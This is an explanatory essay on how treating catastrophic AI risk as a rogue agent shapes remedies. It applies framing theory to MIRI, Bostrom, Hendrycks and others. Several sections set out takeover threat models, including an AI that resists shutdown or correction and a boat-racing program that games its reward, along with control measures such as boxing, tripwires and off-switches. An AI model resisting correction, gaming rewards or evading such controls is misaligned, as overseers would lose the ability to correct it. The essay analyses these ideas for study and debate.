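# How framing catastrophic AI risk as controlling a rogue agent shapes proposed remedies

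## What is a frame, and how can it point towards a remedy?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on the largest scale, such as mass death or a permanent loss of people's say over their own future. A terrorist might use an AI system to design a pathogen, or a government might use one to make itself impossible to remove. In the rogue-agent framing, which this reference examines, the danger is the AI system itself, which pursues its own goals against human wishes and which people must keep under control.

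Writers who frame AI risk as controlling a rogue agent use a few key terms. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Containment means limiting what a system can reach or do, whatever its goals. For example, a laboratory can contain a model by cutting it off from the internet, without changing the model's goals. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the worry about loss of control concerns superintelligence, because people would be unlikely to outwit it, but a weaker system might also escape correction if it copied itself to machines that nobody was checking.

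Critics argue that the rogue-agent framing leads people to favour technical fixes and concentrated authority over changes in law, ownership or the relations between people and AI. Testing this claim requires a definition of framing precise enough for two readers to check whether a text contains the frame.

### Entman's four functions

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman gave a definition that many later researchers adopted. Writers frame a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a recommended remedy. Salience means how easily an audience notices information, finds meaning in it and remembers it. Writers can make a point more salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows.

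Suppose a car hits a cyclist at a junction. The police notes record that the driver was looking at a phone, that the junction has no cycle lane, and that cars hit four other riders there in the same year. Two reporters work from these notes.

| Function | Report about the driver | Report about the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | A driver injured a cyclist | Cars keep hitting cyclists at one junction |
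| Diagnose the cause | The driver was looking at a phone | The road layout puts bicycles in the path of turning cars |
| Judge | The driver was reckless | The council neglected a danger it knew about |
| Recommend | Heavier fines for using a phone at the wheel | A protected cycle lane |

Both reports can be entirely accurate. They differ in what they include and what they leave out. Someone who reads only about the driver never learns of the four earlier collisions and has no reason to think of a cycle lane. Entman held that such omissions may guide an audience as much as anything the text includes. Every text omits nearly everything, so an omission is notable when other informed people were putting forward the missing cause or remedy at the time.

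A text doesn't have to perform all four functions. If the first reporter stops after mentioning the phone and recommends nothing, most readers can still guess that a fitting remedy would involve drivers. A diagnosis can therefore influence the choice of remedy even when nobody proposes one.

In Entman's example of the "cold war" frame, American journalists treated certain civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. His account of the debate before the Gulf War of 1991 bears more closely on remedies. American elites argued over two options, war soon or sanctions first with war probably later. Hardly any of them argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not think the idea newsworthy. Without publicity it won few supporters, so politicians felt no pressure to consider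 it. The disagreement over the two options was real, and people who followed it could easily have believed they were hearing the full range of views. An analyst who counts only the remedies in dispute would likewise mistake them for the full range.

None of this shows that a frame in a text changes anyone's mind. Entman acknowledged this, noting that what stands out to readers depends on the beliefs they already hold. One reader may notice a point mentioned once in an obscure part of the text, while another may miss a point the writer stresses throughout.

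### Finding a frame in a text

Researchers who look for a frame usually find it. Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, reviewed earlier studies and found several in which the researchers explained only that their frames had "emerged" from the material or come from a careful reading. They warn that this risks extracting "researcher frames, not media frames". Assistants who have learned a fixed list of frames add to the problem because they tend to force each new article into a category they already know.

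Matthes and Kohring proposed that coders record the separate elements of Entman's definition rather than whole frames, and that researchers then use a statistical procedure to find combinations that recur. They tried this on existing data about 1,000 *New York Times* articles on biotechnology, 100 for each year from 1992 to 2001. For the problem definition, they used each article's main topic and main actor. For the cause, they used the parties presented as responsible for benefits and risks, and for the moral judgement, the kinds of benefit and risk mentioned. The data did not directly record recommended treatments, so they used whether the article was positive or negative about biotechnology, reasoning that a negative evaluation implies a call to stop.

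Matthes and Kohring turned every code into a yes-or-no variable, kept those that occurred in more than 5% of articles, and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis. This method starts with each article in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least internal variety. The researcher decides when to stop. For 1992 to 1996, going from four groups to three raised the measure of variety by 105 points, while going from three to two raised it by 210. They took the larger increase as a sign that the last merger combined unlike articles, and settled on three groups.

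The largest group, named "Economic Prospect", held 38% of the articles. Business was the main actor in 92% of these, and 75% credited business with the benefits of the technology. The procedure yielded six groups in the articles from 1997 to 2001. These included all three of the earlier frames, which is decent evidence that those frames were not an accident of one sample. One of the new frames, about genetically modified crops and food, was the only negative frame of the decade.

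Coders agree more readily on concrete items, such as who the main actor is, than on a whole frame. They also have less chance to bend an article towards a frame when they do not know which one they are building. On ten American articles, two coders reached an average agreement of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect. In a check on two articles with coders from twelve countries, agreement was 0.82 for the types of risk and benefit, but only 0.70 for positive evaluations and 0.68 for negative ones. The study used those evaluations as a stand-in for the recommended remedy, so the function that matters most to the criticism of the rogue-agent framing had the weakest measure, even in the study that best demonstrates the method. A study of AI texts would do better to code the remedies directly.

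This method still requires judgement, because somebody has to name the clusters, the jump that tells the researcher when to stop is not always clear, and one article may contain several frames. Framing research is generally less rigorous than this. Matthes's *What's in a Frame?* examined 131 framing studies from fifteen journals and found that researchers measured frames imprecisely and reported too little about reliability. Reading a handful of well-known AI essays and announcing their frame is among the most arbitrary approaches. A critic can make it somewhat less arbitrary by choosing the texts by a stated rule, writing down beforehand what would count as each function, and having a second person code the same pages without knowing the hypothesis.

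### Emphasis, rewording and persuasion

To show how powerful frames are, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people will die, 22% chose it. Researchers call this rewording of the same facts equivalence framing. The two reports on the collision are an example of emphasis framing, because each reporter stressed facts that the other left aside. Entman's definition is about emphasis, but his most striking evidence comes from equivalence framing, and one cannot assume that the results carry over.

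Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, based a general objection on this distinction. They argued that under a definition like Entman's, almost any difference between two messages counts as a difference in framing. If people respond differently to the messages, the reason may be that one contained better arguments. The concept also overlaps with the older concepts of agenda-setting, in which heavy coverage makes people think an issue is important, and priming, in which a recently activated idea becomes the standard by which people judge other things. Cacciatore and colleagues wanted researchers to stop using "framing" as an unqualified term and focus on equivalence. They also criticized studies that use clustering to find "frames" in texts without asking how those frames would affect an audience, a criticism that also applies to Matthes and Kohring's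 method.

Two stories in the FrameWorks Institute's *The case for explanatory stories* (2020) illustrate the difficulty. In the conventional story, Maria has no dental insurance, cannot afford treatment, and sees her oral health decline. The explanatory story adds the systemic causes of her situation and some possible policies. Readers of this longer version saw a clearer role for public systems. We could call that a framing effect, or we could say that those readers had just learned about public policies that could help and sensibly took them into account.

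The objection is right about the confusion, but its strict solution, counting only logically equivalent wordings as framing, would exclude the question about AI. No one can reword a story about a rogue system into a logically equivalent story about a negligent company. We can still meet the milder request to say which kind of framing we mean, which here is emphasis framing. This makes it harder for critics of the rogue-agent framing to show bias, because a person who reads an argument that AI systems may resist shutdown, and then favours better means of shutdown, may be reasoning well. Critics have to show that other remedies dropped out of consideration without anyone giving a reason against them.

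In *The Neglect of Power in Recent Framing Research* (2004), Kevin Carragee and Wim Roefs objected that their colleagues catalogued frames and measured effects while paying little attention to who sponsors a frame, with what resources, and against which rivals. Entman had called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", and Carragee and Roefs thought the field had dropped that idea. Their objection implies that anyone studying AI risk should also find out who promotes a description and who would gain from the remedies attached to it. The answer cannot settle whether the description is true, since a company that would profit from a strict licensing regime may still be correct about the danger.

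### Causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone explains how diagnosis shapes remedy in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). She argues that a hardship becomes a public problem only when people stop attributing it to fate and start attributing it to human action that other people could change. Political opponents therefore compete to have their explanation of the cause accepted. The explanation that wins does much to determine who must stop, pay or reform, and who gets the authority to fix the problem.

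*Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of the open textbook *Public Administration*, summarises the four types of causal story in Stone's later work, which the collision at the junction can illustrate. In an accidental story, low sun blinded the driver. Nobody is at fault, and people can ask only for a quick ambulance and good insurance. In an intentional story, the driver meant to hit the cyclist, so the police and the courts should deal with it. In an inadvertent story, a well-meant policy had an unwanted result. The council widened the road to relieve congestion, but cars now take the corner faster, so the council must revise its plan. In a mechanical story, the car's braking software failed, and the manufacturer must recall the cars.

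Stone defines mechanical causes to include things with "no will of their own" that humans have designed, programmed or trained to produce certain consequences. The textbook's example is the false missile alert that Hawaii sent in 2018. An employee's error caused the alert, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system. Someone who stresses the error will want better training or a dismissal, while someone who stresses the flaw will want new software.

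An AI system is hard to place in this scheme. Engineers train it, which suggests a mechanical story in which its maker is responsible. A writer who attributes goals of its own to the system tells a story much closer to an intentional one, although the culprit is then the system itself, which no court can fine.

### Five kinds of remedy

Proposals for dealing with catastrophic AI risk fall roughly into five kinds.

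- Technical control covers remedies that engineers build into or around the AI system, including alignment training, monitoring, containment and shutdown. An example is a program that halts an AI agent as soon as it tries to copy itself to another computer.
- Concentrated authority gives a few bodies the power to build, license, watch or stop advanced AI. A government might forbid anyone to train a very large model without a permit from a single national agency.
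- An institutional remedy is a rule or body that makes developers and users answerable for what they do. A liability law that lets injured people sue a developer would be one.
- A distributive remedy changes who owns AI, profits from it or has a say over it, as when a public fund takes shares in AI companies and pays the dividends to every citizen.
- A relational remedy changes how people, communities and AI systems depend on and answer to one another. A hospital might give nurses and patients a standing right to question how a diagnostic system treats them and to renegotiate its role on the ward.

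These kinds of remedy overlap. A licensing scheme is institutional in the sense that it is a legal rule, but it belongs under concentrated authority when one small body makes every decision. A legal duty to undergo audits is institutional if many independent auditors can do the work, but closer to concentrated authority if only one agency may inspect. Even a shutdown switch, the clearest case of technical control, raises the question of who may press it. When a proposal belongs to two kinds, a coder should record both, because choosing the one that suits the hypothesis would prejudge the result.

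## What does the rogue-agent framing say, and which remedies follow from it?

The worry that machines might escape human control is older than the electronic computer. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces it to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Scientists began proposing remedies after the Second World War. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Norbert Wiener worried in 1960 that "the purpose put into the machine" might not match what people actually want.

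The statistician I. J. Good expected that a capable enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This "explosion" might end in utopia or in the extermination of humanity. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

Good's better-known paper of 1965 called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote this line usually drop its ending, where Good added a condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early. On Barrat's reading, Good thought people needed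 better thinking to get through the nuclear arms race and other dangers. Good therefore believed both that the machine might not obey and that people should hurry to build it. (Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that he later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.)

### From the control problem to a call for a halt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "the control problem". According to *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group, he divided it into two problems. The first is how a sponsor gets a developer to carry out the sponsor's wishes, and the second is how the developer gets the AI to carry out the developer's. Employers have faced versions of the first problem for centuries, so Bostrom concentrated on the second.

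In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed two families of solution. Capability control limits what the AI can do, through methods such as boxing (cutting the system off from the world), stunting (limiting its abilities or information), tripwires that shut it down if it breaches a set limit, and incentives to cooperate. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants. John Danaher, summarising the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that whichever is used has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards nobody may be able to constrain it. Legislators and courts usually learn from accidents, and this deadline leaves them little chance to do so.

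In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists. The statement doesn't mention agents, goals or loss of control, so someone who fears a pathogen designed with AI could sign it as readily as someone who fears a machine takeover. A signature therefore isn't evidence that the signatory accepts the rogue-agent framing.

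The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem. It now thinks the field will not solve that problem in time. MIRI explains why in *The Problem*, which it posted on its website in February 2025 and reposted on the forum LessWrong that August, and asks governments to halt the technology instead.

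### MIRI's argument in Entman's terms

*The Problem* openly performs all four of Entman's functions, so it is easy to code. In the quotations, "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Function | What MIRI argues | In its words |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | AI companies are on course to kill everyone | "building tech that is likely to cause human extinction" |
| Diagnose the cause | The system will have goals nobody intended and will treat correction as an obstacle | "ASI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals" |
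| | Developers are careless | "not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way" |
| Judge | The companies' safety work is minimal and partly for show | "a fig leaf to ward off regulation" |
| Recommend | Governments should halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere | "an effective worldwide ban on its development" |

Under the rogue-agent framing, the machine does the killing, but its makers are at fault. MIRI stresses that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without malice, much as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site.

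If careless developers are part of the cause, audits or a liability law would seem natural remedies. MIRI mentions neither, but it argues against several other options. It thinks a well-funded crash programme on alignment would fail, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one. Burying the system deep underground without a network connection would make it useless. Domestic oversight by the United States and a few allies would leave everyone else free to continue. MIRI also gives a reason to doubt that a change of ownership would help, since it expects the same result whether a company or a military builds the system, in a democracy or a dictatorship.

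Liability is the clearest case of a remedy omitted without a stated reason. Presumably the reason is that nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe. But that is not conclusive, because a developer who expects to pay for small accidents may become more careful long before a large one.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, provide a partial check on this coding. They read the same document using different categories, such as its vision of the future and its view of human agency, and also found a machine that pursues its own objectives, a complaint about unserious laboratories, and an international "off switch" as the remedy. They describe MIRI as asking governments to halt or strictly regulate development, which is slightly milder than MIRI's position that no one should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can survive it. Because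 they chose one manifesto from each camp, their findings support the coding of this document but are weak evidence about other writing on existential risk.

### The inference, premise by premise

Stripped of its details, MIRI's argument has four premises.

1. Someone builds an AI system that can carry out long and difficult plans, and such a system behaves as though it has goals.
2. Those goals differ from the ones its makers intended.
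3. The system resists correction, because a changed or inactive system is less likely to achieve its present goals.
4. The system is capable enough to win the conflict that follows.

MIRI illustrates the first premise with the chess program Stockfish, which finds a new route to winning whatever its opponent does and needs no feelings to do so. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so companies that want AI to manage large projects will get goal-directed systems even if they don't set out to build them.

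On the second premise, MIRI compares training to natural selection, which selected for reproduction but produced people who crave sugar and fat. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a small case from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets. The program found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it scored more than it would have by finishing the race, although it kept crashing and set its boat on fire. This is decent evidence that training can produce the wrong objective, but it's no evidence of resistance, since the researchers could end the game at any time.

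Hendrycks and his co-authors support the third premise with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. For the fourth, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed.

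Critics have mostly attacked the third premise. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two of them. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought people could always pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station, and the writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) challenges the premise more systematically by examining whether the leading informal and formal accounts of the shutdown problem support the claim that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult. It concludes that a clearer view of the problem may weaken traditional arguments for existential risk.

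The coffee example shows, at most, that an AI system would have a motive to avoid shutdown, not that it would have the power to prevent it. If advanced systems have the motive without the power, tripwires and an ordinary power switch could be enough, and the case for a worldwide ban becomes much weaker. MIRI needs the fourth premise to rule this out, and that premise depends on a forecast about capability.

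People who accept all four premises still have three broad responses, which act on different premises and need different things to be true.

| Response | Premise it acts on | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the system's goals | 2 | Developers can instil the right goals, and check that they have done so, before the system can resist retraining |
| Restrict the system's actions | 4 | People can still detect and stop dangerous behaviour, and the system is still useful within its limits |
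| Do not build the system | 1 | Governments can find and stop every project that might succeed |

*Why we need friendly AI* favours giving the machine humane values and describes confinement as much harder than it sounds. MIRI also once focused on shaping goals, but now thinks that only the third response can work in the time available. It changed its position because it revised its estimate of how soon researchers could solve alignment. It still believes that superintelligence would have goals and would resist correction.

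The reading group's notes include two further responses. A participant suggests building something with strong cognitive abilities that isn't an agent, which would remove the first premise without a ban. The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AIs may have different values from ours, but argues that it matters more whether they live under the same institutions as we do, because we trust our neighbours without knowing that they share our values. This institutional remedy works only while the institutions can still bind the AIs, so it too depends on denying or delaying the fourth premise.

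### Four causes in one document

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe four sources of catastrophe and make separate recommendations for each. The authors and the stakes stay roughly constant while the cause varies, which makes this a better comparison than one between MIRI and a critic of technology companies. Those two would differ in politics, expertise and much else, so comparing them would tell us little about framing.

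| Source of risk | Type of cause | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Biosecurity; restricted access to dangerous models; research on detecting misuse; legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI |
| AI race | Structural | Safety regulation; documentation of training data; human oversight of important decisions; AI for cyberdefence; international coordination; public control of general-purpose AI |
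| Organisational failure | Accidental | Outside testers who look for hazards; proof of safety before training; staged release; review before publication; incident plans; a chief risk officer and internal audit; review of major decisions; safe design principles; strong information security; at least 30% of research scientists on safety |
| Rogue AI | Internal to the AI | No deployment in the riskiest settings; an international off-switch; legal liability for cloud providers; research on controlling AI |

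The authors acknowledge that the remedy depends on the cause of the risk. They write that social and technical measures can both address the other three risks, while controlling AI "requires a greater proportion of technical effort". The research they recommend for rogue AI is all technical: making the models that supervise other models harder to fool, making AI systems honest, understanding their inner workings, and finding and removing hidden abilities.

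Only one of the four recommendations for rogue AI is purely technical. Liability for cloud providers would require a law, and the rule about risky settings restricts companies. The off-switch requires engineering, but also agreement among the United States, Britain and China on when to use it. The list for malicious use also has one purely technical item out of four. Counting recommendations is a crude measure, since a research programme may cost far more than a rule, but it gives no evidence that institutional remedies disappear when the AI itself is treated as the culprit.

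The more revealing change is in who is liable for the harm. Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues would make developers liable for what their AIs do, partly because AIs "may also fail to act as their users intend". That reason applies at least as well to a rogue AI, but the rogue-AI list places liability on the cloud provider whose computers the AI is running on. It omits developer liability, the chief risk officer and the internal audit. Public control of AI, the closest any of the lists comes to a distributive remedy, appears only under the AI race. The chapter on rogue AIs contains little about changing the companies that build them.

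The authors probably didn't intend that reader to stop there. They wrote the four lists to complement one another, and several remedies appear in more than one. Customer identity checks help keep models away from terrorists and also support the off-switch. International coordination slows a race and is necessary for the off-switch. Safety research appears under both organisational failure and rogue AI. The authors also describe how an AI race and weak safety practices could lead a company to release a system that nobody can control. Regulating the race could therefore prevent a rogue AI. They conclude that people working on existential risk have concentrated on targeted measures such as control research and should now take up broader ones.

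Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar point about extinction alone. They identify five possible routes, four in which a state, an institution, an individual or the AI intends to kill, and a fifth in which no one does. Humanity has to block all five. The superintelligence MIRI describes does not fit neatly into any one route, because it might kill people deliberately to remove a rival or incidentally while using up their resources.

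### Several ways to survive the same agent

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They ask how each premise could be false and arrive at four "survival stories". In the two plateau stories AI never becomes extremely powerful, and in the other two it does but humanity survives.

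| Story | Why humanity survives | Main obstacle | What the story recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | Rapid progress, backed by money and talent | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Little agreement about the danger, and a race that nobody can stop alone | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
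| Alignment | The AI's goals do not lead it to destroy us | Competition over resources and over who is in control | Research alignment, and treat AI systems as partners with rights |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks accumulate | Prevent accidents, and invest in monitoring and shutdown |

Some of these recommendations conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so the public sees no disaster and nobody bans further research. Ten years later, a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. The successful oversight in 2030 removed the best chance of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should allow such accidents, since preventing any one of them may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But they think someone who puts their hopes in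 a ban has reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, and to hold the whole industry responsible rather than a few bad actors. MIRI's own goal can therefore support an institutional remedy that MIRI never mentions.

The recommendation to treat AIs as partners also follows from the rogue-agent framing. Cappelen and colleagues argue that trying to control AI would itself give it a reason to fight, and that a system with rights may be more willing to coexist. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, would ideally have developers understand AI well enough to avoid building anything that deserves rights. Economists have shown that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI argues that this won't secure coexistence if the stronger party gains more by taking over, just as people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. The disagreement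 depends on whether people would have anything to offer AI or any way to hold it to a bargain, and none of these authors has evidence about that.

Cappelen and colleagues also use the four stories to estimate the probability of destruction. They treat each story as a layer of protection and multiply the chances that the layers fail:

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here t, c, a and o are the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each assuming that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of success, the total risk is 6.25%. At 10% it is about 66%, and at 90% it is one in ten thousand. These inputs are guesses, so the formula is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating the risk. Halving any one layer's chance of failure halves the total risk, provided that the other factors stay the same.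 Someone who accepts that AI may be a hostile agent therefore still has to work out whether the next million dollars would reduce the risk more if spent on alignment research or on campaigning for a treaty.

The choice also depends on the time period. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and over that time even very good oversight looks weak. A yearly risk of one in a thousand gives humanity about a 14% chance of surviving two thousand years, but the total risk over twenty years is only about 2%. Someone who only needs oversight to hold until researchers solve alignment can reasonably rate it much higher, without disagreeing about what the AI would do.

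### How tightly the framing binds its remedies

The rogue-agent framing constrains the timing of a remedy more than its type. If the world might not recover from the first major failure, a remedy has to work beforehand, and a fund to compensate survivors would be pointless. Alignment and containment can work beforehand, but so can an audit, a treaty or a liability law that developers fear. Writers worried about a machine that might not obey have reached different remedies. Good recommended building it soon, MIRI at first recommended aligning it and later recommended banning it, and Cappelen and colleagues find a case for giving it rights. Their choice of remedy also depended on their beliefs about how hard alignment is, how much time remains and whether governments can cooperate.

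Distributive remedies have the weakest connection to the framing. None of these authors derives a change in ownership from the premise that an AI might resist its makers, and MIRI's claim that it makes no difference who builds the AI counts against doing so. Ownership becomes relevant when we ask why anyone would build such a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that companies and states are racing for profit and power, and they propose public control in their chapter on that race.

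## Can the framing be criticised without denying the danger?

In 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That October, Ball replied in the *Prospect* article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed this story on the public and cultivates a myth of "super-smart men (it's always men)". Ball argued that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities, but the article's headline is itself a firm claim about the probabilities, since it says AI won't kill us.

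Critics of the rogue-agent framing often run together four claims in this way:

1. The danger is not real.
2. The people who warn of it have suspect motives.
3. Describing the danger as a rogue agent changes which remedies people consider.
4. The remedies left out would be worth having even if the danger is real.

Only the two claims about remedies concern framing. Someone can accept both and still expect a superintelligence to resist its makers. And if legislators ignored the framing, it would have no effect on policy, even if the danger were imaginary and the people warning of it were cynical.

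### Denying the danger

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. Most takeover scenarios depend on this idea. In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". If he is right, any effort governments put into controlling AGI is wasted, and we don't need a theory of framing to explain why. The charge of distraction needs some other support if he is wrong.

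*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) judges that, as of November 2025, the existential-risk thesis is "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". That judgement can go out of date as AI systems improve, so critics who rest their whole case against the framing on it will have to revisit their argument whenever the evidence changes.

A milder form of denial builds on the reply that people could always pull the plug. It accepts that a hostile superintelligence is possible but adds that people would have earlier chances to stop it, such as declining to build it or keeping it away from weapons. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Like MIRI, they expect a superintelligence to outwit people, so they doubt that checkpoints would work once someone has built it.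 The two sides disagree about what the system could do, and they would still disagree if they described the danger in the same words.

### Suspect motives

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talk up future catastrophes because this makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. It also lets their companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made. Kayser-Bril contrasts this strategy with that of American cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

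As evidence, Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then ignored it. He also says that Musk had used the same trick before, promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California. He can only guess at what the executives intended. He writes that they may have agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, but more likely they saw that the story was powerful and used it.

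People who call for a moratorium and then ignore it may be acting cynically, but they may also sincerely believe that rivals would have carried on regardless. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down risks, and that exaggerating them would be a dangerous strategy for a company that wants less regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted the public to fear its products would have had little reason to do that. A commercial motive also doesn't easily explain the warnings of Coxon, who left the industry's payroll, or Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks.

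Even if Kayser-Bril is right about every executive, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief by its origin when that origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her position may still be correct. Even a magic eight-ball gives the right answer half the time, so to infer that a belief is false, a critic would need to show that its source is "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones. Commercial interest in a frightening story is not obviously anti-reliable, because the story would sell whether or not it was true.

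Klement also identifies a case in which a belief's origins do matter. People sometimes argue that a belief must be true because the best explanation for why others hold it is that they are in a position to know. A better explanation undermines that argument. Ball complains that journalists reason this way about AI, assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. Critics can fairly answer them by pointing to the industry's interests, but this removes at most one reason for believing in the danger. MIRI's argument that a capable system would resist correction does not depend on who presents it, so to refute it, critics have to find a false premise or a faulty inference.

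The same rule applies to critics and their opponents. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to read their paper carefully, but it doesn't make any of their objections wrong.

Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, asks whether tracing a belief to its origins can be valuable even when it involves a fallacy. It can be valuable for studying framing, because knowing a motive helps us decide where to look for an effect. If companies want legislators to stop discussing discrimination, we can compare what legislators discussed before and after the companies began to warn of extinction. Kayser-Bril makes a rough comparison of this kind. He says that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021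 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

This sequence would be evidence about remedies even if every executive were sincere. But it is weak evidence, because ChatGPT came out between the earlier documents and the speech, which would have changed the discussion anyway, and because politicians can want a weaker law for reasons unrelated to extinction.

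### What a gendered reading can show

In her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) examined how British newspapers covered existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Her search found 423 articles, of which 196 were relevant, and she chose five for close reading. She concluded that the articles present AI as a technological myth, drawing on science fiction and relying heavily on a few prominent figures such as Musk, Hinton and Sam Altman. Every source in the five articles was a man from the global north, and one of the few women mentioned appeared only because someone had misused her picture.

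None of this makes the warnings less likely to be true, since a prediction about machines is not more likely to be wrong because a man made it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasoning people use about AI risk, records one speaker who went further and held that talk of existential risk reflects male status anxiety rather than an objective assessment. But even if status anxiety did explain why some men issue warnings, it would not affect whether an AI system resists shutdown.

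A gendered reading is more useful for finding omissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* distinguishes biases that cause errors from biases that merely limit what an inquiry covers. Research with a limiting bias can succeed on its own terms, and exposing the bias shows that there is room for research that starts from other interests. Likewise, a newspaper's narrow choice of sources can leave out proposals that other people would have made. (The feminist charge that the wish to control AI expresses an ideal of mastery is a larger claim.)

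Horváthová thinks the articles neglect the dominance of a few large companies, the question of who controls AI development, and the inequalities that AI makes worse. These omissions could hide remedies such as competition law. But before blaming the omissions on the gender of the sources, we would want to know two things that a close reading of five articles can't establish: whether women were proposing such remedies at the time, and whether articles that quoted women gave the remedies more space.

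Some of Horváthová's own findings count against the idea that existential risk crowds out other subjects. Most of the 196 articles mentioned it only in passing. The five she read closely tended to raise it briefly, often by quoting someone famous, and then move on to matters such as job losses, disinformation or the Scottish economy. Horváthová also acknowledges that her politics are left-wing and that she began the project because she had already noticed the media's interest in distant apocalypses. Her dissertation is useful for deciding what to look for in a larger study with several coders, but it can't establish how common the omissions are.

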